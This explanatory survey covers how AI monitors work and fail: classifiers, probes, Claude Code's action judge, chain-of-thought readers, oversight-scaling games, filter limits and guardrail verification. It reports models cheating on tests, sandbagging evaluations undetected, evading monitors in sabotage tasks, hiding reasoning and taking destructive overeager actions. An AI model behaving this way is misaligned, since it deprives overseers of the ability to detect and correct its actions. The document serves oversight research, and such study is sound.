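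Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and the combined score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, describes such cascades and traces them to a 2001 method for finding objects in photographs. That method rejected most candidates with a test that needed little computation and ran the more demanding tests only on the rest.

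### Language models that judge actions

Unlike a chatbot, whose answers can do harm only if somebody uses them, an agent can delete files itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user for permission before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93 percent of these requests, and many stopped reading them carefully. In auto mode, a language model decides whether to allow these actions instead of the user.

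This monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations because a well-written argument that a deletion is safe might persuade the monitor too. It also removes the results of tool calls, since a web page or file could contain instructions planted by an attacker. The monitor then decides whether the user authorised the action. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project) and the agent tries to delete them from the shared server, the monitor should block the deletion because it is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

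The monitor first answers yes or no on whether to block an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it rereads the same record and reasons step by step before deciding. The table shows how this second stage changes the errors.

| Test set | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls: false alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
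| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be between about 10 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not necessarily agreed to let the AI overwrite its history.

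If false alarms occur independently at a rate of 0.4 percent, an agent that makes 200 checked calls has about a 55 percent chance of at least one. The session therefore continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, and a person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the monitor with human reviewers. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked through a series of permission requests, one of which showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected that command 13.6 percent of the time, while the monitor blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Their rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

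This supports the Etzionis' conclusion, although the main obstacle was inattention rather than the system's opacity. However, Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because the code wasn't theirs. That doesn't easily explain such a large gap, but a careful engineer protecting a live database would probably do much better than 13.6 percent. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

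### Readers of the chain of thought

A record of an agent's actions often doesn't show why the agent took them. If a coding agent edits a test that its program has failed, it may be correcting a faulty test or cheating. Its chain of thought may show which, for example if the agent wrote that the easiest solution is to make the test always pass.

In early work on this method, OpenAI used the language model GPT-4o, with a simple prompt, to read a more advanced model's reasoning during training. GPT-4o was effective at flagging reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. This is closer to the circuit breaker than the chemistry example, because a weaker model can recognise an openly stated plan to cheat even if it couldn't have solved the task.

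The method works only on reasoning that the model writes in readable form. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language, though OpenAI researchers said they had limited how much it does this.

| Monitor | What it reads | Most useful for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifier | Requests and answers | Stopping dangerous information | Requests in code, harm through actions |
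| Probe | Activations | Screening all traffic cheaply | Harm unlike its training examples |
| Judge of actions | Instructions and tool calls | Blocking an action before it runs | Harmful intent behind ordinary actions |
| Reader of the chain of thought | Written reasoning | Detecting intent, such as cheating | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |

A probe also needs access to the network's internals, so an outside company usually can't add one to a model it rents. Anthropic regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary, because a model that hides its intent may still take an action that breaks a rule.

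### When harm is rare

A monitor can have a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose an agent completes 10 million runs, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with a detection rate of 95 percent catches 95 of them. If its false alarm rate is 0.1 percent, it also flags about 10,000 harmless runs, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine.

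In general, if a share p of all runs is harmful, the detection rate is d and the false alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are genuine is

d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p)).

Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because even perfect detection would add only five genuine alarms. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent would leave 1,000 false alarms, so about 9 percent of alarms would be genuine. For half of them to be genuine, the monitor could flag only about one in 105,000 harmless runs.

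Tests often hide this problem because harmful cases make up a much larger share of them than of real use. If half the runs in a test are harmful, 99.9 percent of the same monitor's alarms are correct.

The usual remedy is a second check on the flagged runs. A reviewer who needs ten minutes per alarm would take almost 1,700 hours to check all 10,095. If a slower monitor with a detection rate of 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent checks them first, it passes on about 90 harmful runs and 100 harmless ones, which a person could review in 32 hours. The second monitor would miss five more harmful runs, bringing the total missed to ten.

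This calculation assumes that the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated. If the first monitor flags legitimate security research because it resembles hacking, the second may well do the same, in which case most of the false alarms will remain. A probe and a text classifier are a promising pair because they may make different mistakes.

### Measuring what the reasoning reveals

A company that relies on readable reasoning needs to know how much that reasoning reveals. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, so it depends on both the monitor and the agent. The study measures it with 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which fall into three types.

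Intervention tests change something in the task and check whether the monitor can identify the change's influence. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question in 20 of 100 runs. Researchers then add a note that a professor favours B, and the model answers B in 70 of 100 runs. The note presumably caused about 50 of those answers, so a good monitor should find signs of the note's influence in the reasoning of about that many runs. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes this as asking why a model gave its answer.

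Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires one of two theorems. Experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took.

In outcome-property tests, the monitor predicts a property of the result that the researchers can check separately, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of the evaluations, scores the outcome tests by the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases left unflagged. A monitor that flags everything scores √(1 × 0) = 0, while an ordinary average would give it 0.5. But the score doesn't account for how rare harm is. The monitor in the earlier calculation would score about 0.97, even though fewer than one in 100 of its alarms are genuine.

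OpenAI found that reading the chain of thought was substantially more effective than reading only actions and final outputs in almost every setting. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Results were generally good, but monitorability was very low in a test of whether models' reasoning reveals sycophancy (adjusting an answer to please the user).

Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and so did monitors that put more effort into reasoning. The extra effort helped more when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and answer. People who want a weaker, trusted model to oversee a stronger one can therefore partly make up for the difference in capability by giving the monitor more time to reason, but the monitor still can't recover information that the agent never wrote down.

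Developers can also make the agent easier to monitor by using a smaller model and having it reason for longer. Such a model tends to reveal more than an equally capable larger one that reasons briefly. OpenAI calls the extra computing, and any small loss of ability, a "monitorability tax". The evidence for this trade-off comes from a series of models that OpenAI trained only once each, and one of them did not fit the trend.

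Another method is to ask the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it used a hint. This helped most when the agent had reasoned little the first time. The agent's new chain of thought helped the monitor more than its answer did, so the agents apparently revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user.

In 2025, OpenAI concluded that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, but this may no longer be true. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter output can't fully explain the decrease.

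### Legibility and coverage

OpenAI's tests require specially designed tasks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes an easier check that works on existing chains of thought. A language model grades each one from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. Legibility is whether the user who set the task can read and follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer.

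The Google DeepMind researchers illustrate the scales by asking, in English, for the length of the third side of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4.

| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras's theorem and works through to 5 | 4 | 4 |
| The same reasoning in German | 0 | 4 |
| Says only that it must compute √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |

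The researchers graded chains of thought only on hard problems, because a model can solve an easy one without writing its reasoning down, and any text it does write may be an explanation made up afterwards. They also left out wrong answers, since a model that fails at a problem often writes confused text. To check the scores, they deliberately damaged good chains of thought. Encoding the text lowered the legibility scores, and deleting steps lowered the coverage scores, as expected.

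The written reasoning of five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 97 and 100 percent for legibility and between 95 and 100 percent for coverage. DeepSeek-R1 lost some points for switching into Chinese. These scores measure how models write when they have no reason to hide anything, and they don't show that a model used the reasoning it wrote. Emmons and colleagues offer the measure as an early warning for developers who change how they train a model, and advise against training models to score well on it.

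### Whether monitors notice invalid arguments

Readable and complete reasoning is useful only if the monitor can judge it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) tested this with 237 solutions to 79 difficult physics questions. Three leading models wrote the solutions in numbered steps, and the researchers identified the first false step, if any, in each solution with help from physicists and other language models. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer and 24 reached the right answer despite a mistake in reasoning.

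Eight language models then acted as monitors. When they were not given the correct answer, their balanced accuracy was 0.637, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of sound solutions left unflagged. The best monitor, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 0.844. DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 97 percent of the faulty solutions, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including 92 percent of the sound ones.

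When the researchers supplied the correct answer, the monitors' average balanced accuracy rose to 0.796. A program that only compared final answers would score 0.888, because it would catch the 83 wrong answers among the 107 faulty solutions and raise no false alarms. The rise therefore doesn't show that the monitors checked the reasoning better. Their detection rate rose by 30 percentage points for solutions with a wrong answer. For solutions with a right answer and a faulty argument, it fell by 8 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

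In a second experiment, the researchers kept the solutions unchanged but gave seven of the monitors false information about the answer. When the researchers presented a faulty solution's wrong answer as the correct one, the monitors' detection rate was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer. It was also much lower than with no answer; Fable 5's rate, for example, fell from 83 percent without an answer to 19 percent with the false one. When they paired sound solutions with a wrong answer presented as correct, the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83 percent of the new flags the monitor blamed a correct step in the middle of the argument.

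The second experiment is stronger evidence because each comparison uses the same text. Only 24 solutions combined a right answer with a faulty argument, and the answer depended on the mistake in only two of them. The mistakes were also ordinary, and nobody had tried to hide them.

The same effect may influence the coverage scores, since the grading model's input indicates that every answer it grades is correct, and the model may overlook gaps in the reasoning. The effect could matter more for a coding agent, because a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning often has the program's test results too. If a pass influences the monitor as a matching answer did here, the monitor will be most lenient when an agent has passed the tests by cheating. Developers could check for this by running the monitor on the same reasoning with and without the test results.

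## Why AI monitors fail and how they are checked

A second monitor helps most when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful cases. If their misses are independent, both miss the same case only 1 percent of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share that gets past both is

0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055,

or 5.5 percent. The second monitor then removes less than half of the first one's misses, when it should have removed nine tenths.

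Adding more monitors may hardly help if their errors are correlated. The correlation can be 0.5, for example, if all the monitors give the same verdict on half of the cases, perhaps because they learned from the same data, and err independently on the rest. If each monitor alone misses 10 percent, two together miss 5.5 percent and three miss 5.05 percent, but the miss rate stays above 5 percent however many are added.

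### Do language models share mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the measure removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose each question has four options and two models are each right 80 percent of the time. If they erred independently, they would both be right on 64 percent of questions and pick the same wrong option on about 1.3 percent, so the expected agreement is about 65 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, κ is about 0.42. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

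Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

They also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51 percent against 41). A monitor may therefore be most lenient towards the mistakes it would make itself.

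Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* cites a study of over 350 models in which two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. With four options, chance alone would give 33 percent. Answering exam questions is quite different from monitoring, though, and the result doesn't show that monitors overlook the same deliberate harm.

Developers can measure how much two monitors' errors overlap by running both on the same harmful cases. If each misses 20 of 200 and their errors are independent, both would miss about two of the same cases. If both missed the same 11, the second monitor would add much less than its own detection rate suggests.

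### When the monitored system is more capable

A monitor can also fail because the system it watches is better at the task. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a "Guard" and a usually more capable "Houdini" that tries to get past it. They rate both with Elo scores, which chess federations use to rank players. A Guard with score G beats a Houdini with score H with probability

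p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

If the Guard and the Houdini have equal scores, the Guard wins half the time. It wins 24 percent of the time if the Houdini is 200 points ahead, and 9 percent if the Houdini is 400 points ahead.

General ability and skill at a particular game are different things, so each model also has a general score, taken from a website where people vote on models' answers. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and finally levels off. They tried four games:

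- In Mafia, a group of players tries to identify a hidden opponent.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for a hidden flaw that the Houdini has put into a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI system from escaping a fictional company.

In Debate and Wargames, greater capability helped the Guards but barely helped the Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, it helped the Houdinis more than the Guards, because more capable Houdinis more often produced a working flaw. Their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of less capable Houdinis.

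One proposal for overseeing a much more capable model is a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose that skill as a Guard (the overseer) and skill as a Houdini (the model trying to evade oversight) each rise one point for every point of general ability, and that any model is 400 points better as a Guard than as a Houdini. Overseeing a system 400 points more capable then succeeds 50 percent of the time in one step. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76 percent of the time each, or 58 percent together. Four steps lower the total to 52 percent, because every step must succeed. Without the Guard's 400-point advantage, using a chain reduces the success rate from 9 percent with one step to 6 percent with two.

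For a 400-point gap in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate that such chains would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. The rates fall as the gap grows.

These worrying numbers are projections. In the Backdoor Code games that the models actually played, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half the time against the weakest Guards, so the 10 percent must come from extending the fitted lines to stronger systems. Wargames was a role-play in which another language model decided who had won. The differences between the games are probably more useful than the exact rates. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than its opponent does.

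### Filters with less computing power

A filter usually has to use much less computing than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can make the filter's task impossible, under an assumption from cryptography that some problems cannot be solved in less than a known amount of computing time. Suppose that a text is harmful or harmless depending on the answer to a problem that takes a minute to solve. A model with an hour can work out the answer, but a filter that must respond within a second can only guess. So for some models, no fast filter can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The paper proves a similar limit for filters on outputs in certain settings.

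The theorem shows that such models and texts can exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. It also assumes that the filter has clearly less computing time than the model, receives only the text, and must let harmless texts through. A filter that rejects everything it can't interpret avoids the problem, but it also refuses some legitimate users.

A probe avoids another of the assumptions because it reads numbers that the model has already computed. It could in principle use a result that an outside filter wouldn't have time to reproduce, but it might not recognise that result as harmful. Ball, Gluch and colleagues conclude that external filters can't make a model safe and that judgment has to be part of the model.

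### Losing readable reasoning

A monitor that reads the chain of thought depends on the model continuing to write down what matters. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from the time of GPT-5.4, tested whether 13 models could change their reasoning on request, for example by writing it only in lowercase letters. None complied more than 15.4 percent of the time. OpenAI found this reassuring, since a model that can't control its reasoning text probably can't disguise it, but warned that this inability might not last.

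It apparently did not. Forkast reports that this score rose from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning.

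OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That number is hard to interpret alone, because if the monitor relies on the chain of thought, a model that behaves just as badly but reveals half as much will also get half as many flags. Tests that check the model's actions directly are better evidence.

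OpenAI now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, and says it needs ways to audit a model that don't depend on reading its reasoning.

Astra's design is also a concern because its looped transformer passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the reasoning can take place in numbers before any text appears. Several experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, urged the company behind Astra to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

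### Training a model to reveal more

Developers can unintentionally make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. If they reward the model for short reasoning, it may leave out steps that a monitor needs. If they penalise it whenever a monitor finds something incriminating, it may learn to omit the evidence from its reasoning while continuing the behaviour. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues try to reverse such damage with further training.

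Their method rewards reasoning that helps to predict the model's output. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. The reward for one of them is essentially

log (probability of the answer after its own reasoning / average probability of the answer over all the chains).

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 after three other chains of thought. The average of all four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the reasoning made no difference to the answer, all four probabilities would be equal and the reward would be zero.

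The training concentrates on the least informative chains of thought. It also penalises the model for changing which answers it gives after a given piece of reasoning, because otherwise it could raise its reward by inventing a private code. The training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one.

Anwar and colleagues tested this on models deliberately made hard to monitor. The last column of the table shows the misbehaviour rate multiplied by the share the monitor missed.

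| Test model | Misbehaviour | Share the monitor detected | Undetected misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model that cheats on tests | 86.3% → 26.6% | 1.4% → 37.4% | 85% → 17% |
| Customer-service model that denies product defects | 55.6% → 24.5% | 39.5% → 93.1% | 34% → 2% |

The coding model improved mostly because it cheated less. Undetected cheating would have fallen to 26 percent even if the monitor had still detected only 1.4 percent. False alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent.

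The third test used a model trained to reason briefly. On one set of science questions, the method recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length. On a set of mathematics problems, it recovered only 24 percent of the lost monitorability. The claim in the paper's summary that the method recovers "most or all" of the loss seems generous for this case.

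The method also made some undamaged models easier to monitor, but it often made their reasoning longer. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether it works on stronger agents whose reasoning became unclear on its own, or whether the gains persist through later training. Better written reasoning also can't reveal what a looped model computes before it writes.

### What a monitor doesn't see

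All these monitors need a record to read. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) argues that a separate monitor will always have gaps, because one team decides what an agent can do and another decides what the monitor covers. If a company gives its agent a new tool without connecting it to the monitor, the monitor can't report what the agent does with that tool.

If each of an agent's actions independently has a 1 percent chance of going unmonitored, the chance that at least one of 100 actions goes unmonitored is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. For 1,000 actions, it is 99.996 percent.

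An unseen action isn't necessarily harmful, however. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, and harmful actions are no more likely than others to go unseen, the chance of an unseen harmful action among 1,000 actions is about 0.1 percent. This estimate fails if the agent looks for routes the monitor doesn't cover, because even a small gap may then be enough for a harmful action to go unseen.

One reply is that a monitor can also block actions. McCann accepts that such a monitor can prevent violations, but says that it is then no longer a monitor. In the Etzionis' terms, it is an enforcer, so part of the disagreement is about words. An enforcer can still miss violations, because one that checks an agent's emails can't stop a web request that never reaches it. The agent's builders have to make sure that every action passes through the enforcer.

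McCann proposes building this into the software. The agent's code can only compute and produce requests, such as "send this email", and a single component carries out or refuses each one. That component only checks permissions, like an operating system that stops a program from deleting files, and doesn't have to predict what the code will do. On McCann's own system, the check added no measurable delay.

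This is a good design for new systems, but McCann notes that most existing agents would have to be rebuilt, and that the component will enforce whatever policy it is given, even a bad one. A permission check also doesn't detect whether a permitted email contains confidential data. The system still needs a monitor to judge the content, but that monitor now receives every email.

### Verifying a guardrail classifier

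Developers usually test the classifiers that screen a chatbot's traffic by attacking them, but a classifier that passes may still fail against attacks they did not try. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) built three such classifiers to detect toxic text, using the language models GPT-2, BERT and Llama-3.1-8B, and applied formal verification to them.

Verifying a whole transformer would give very loose bounds, so they verify only its last step. The transformer turns a prompt into a list of numbers x, and the last step computes the score σ(w·x + b), where σ is the sigmoid. The classifier flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold τ. Kezins and colleagues collected the lists for 10,000 prompts known to be toxic and drew boxes around them. If every number xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest possible value before the sigmoid is

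z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

The sigmoid always rises with its input, so if σ(z_min) is above τ, the classifier flags every point in the box. For example, suppose w = (2, −1) and b = 0, with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The score is lowest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, where z is 1 and the score is 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, this proves that the classifier flags the whole box. If x₁ could be as low as 0.2, z_min would be −0.6 and the score 0.35, so the classifier would miss some points in the box. Interval bounds were loose for whole networks, but here they are exact because the last step is a single weighted sum.

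All three classifiers had gaps, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones. A gap is a point in activation space that real prompts may never produce. Kezins and colleagues reply that some of the toxic prompts used to draw the boxes had scores as low as 0.002 to 0.07. The classifiers therefore do miss real prompts, but this also makes the proof less informative, because a box drawn around a missed prompt is bound to fail. Running the classifier on the 10,000 prompts would have revealed those misses. A box drawn around only the prompts that a classifier catches would test whether it also catches the points between them.

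The second method replaces the boxes with normal distributions fitted to the same lists of numbers. A weighted sum of normally distributed numbers is also normally distributed, so a formula gives the probability that a point drawn from the fitted distribution is flagged. Kezins and colleagues call this the certified coverage. They calculated it for the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, and for a lower one that caught all 100 toxic prompts in a test set. The false alarms below are calculated from the published precision figures.

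| Classifier | Toxic prompts caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 100 harmless | Certified coverage | False alarms at the lower threshold | Coverage at the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85 | 25 | 90% | 83 | 98% |
| Llama | 100 | 3 | 80% | 3 | 80% |
| BERT | 86 | 6 | 55% | 59 | 100% |

Coverage is a poor guide to which classifier is best. Llama made by far the fewest errors on the test set but has lower coverage than GPT-2, perhaps because its lists of numbers were so long that the researchers had to fit a simpler distribution. BERT reaches full coverage only at a threshold that flags more than half of the harmless prompts. The certificates also don't cover other kinds of harm, and they depend on the normal distributions describing toxic prompts well, which nobody has proved. The work does show that exact checks on part of a large classifier take very little computation.

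### FormalJudge

Language models often make mistakes when they have to keep track of several conditions at once. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to collect the facts and a formal solver to handle the logic.

In their example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. FormalJudge works through the case as follows:

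1. A language model breaks the request into simple conditions.
2. Ordinary code reads prices and dates from the booking records, and the language model answers any questions that need interpretation.
3. The system writes the conditions as formulas: 750 ≤ 800, and if there is a flight, the hotel date must not be earlier than the arrival date.
4. The solver finds that the first condition holds and the second doesn't, so it rejects the bookings.

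The verdict is right, but the second formula doesn't quite match the request. It would accept a hotel booking that starts on 17 March, which would leave the traveller without a room for a night, and the solver can't detect this mismatch.

The table gives the average accuracy over seven agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model in every method.

| Benchmark | Language model alone | Language model writing Python checks | FormalJudge |
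|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Following a user's conditions | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Fabricated results | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge also worked when the judge was less capable than the agent. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, it detected deception by a 72-billion-parameter agent with over 90 percent accuracy, whereas ordinary judges got worse as the agents got larger. Like the monitor in Claude Code, it ignores the agent's explanations.

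Three language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself, chose the "correct" verdicts in these tests by vote. High accuracy therefore means close agreement with other models, which may share the judge's mistakes.

Formal proof also probably does not explain the gain over Python, since both methods should agree on whether 750 is at most 800 once the facts are fixed. Most of the benefit probably comes from asking small, separate questions. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues say the remaining errors arise mainly when the language model splits up the request or extracts the facts.

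### Who guards the guardians

If one AI system checks another, something still has to check the checker. For proofs, the chain of checkers can end with a program small enough for people to verify completely. No such program exists for judging whether an email is harmful, so people have to make the final check. In the Etzionis' proposal, they also control the off switch.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers of human oversight. In real time, a person corrects single outputs, as when a radiologist changes an AI-written report. At the systemic level, developers look at many cases together and retrain or redesign the system. At the compliance level, officers enforce laws and contracts. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people carry responsibility but can't prevent harm.

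The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were reviewing them in real time. People may be more useful overseeing the system as a whole, where they don't have to stay alert through hundreds of routine requests.

One way to check a monitor is to review a random sample of the runs it didn't flag. If 300 such runs contain no harm, the reviewers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of unflagged runs are harmful. But to show that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would need to review about 300,000 runs, which is rarely practical.

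When a harm is rare, operators can test the monitor by planting known harmful cases among its normal work. If it catches 90 of 100, its true detection rate for cases of that kind is probably between 82 and 95 percent. The operators can decide in advance which results would lead them to withdraw the monitor and restrict the agent until the monitor is repaired. They also have to keep writing new cases, because a monitor may learn to recognise the old ones and still miss a new kind of harm.
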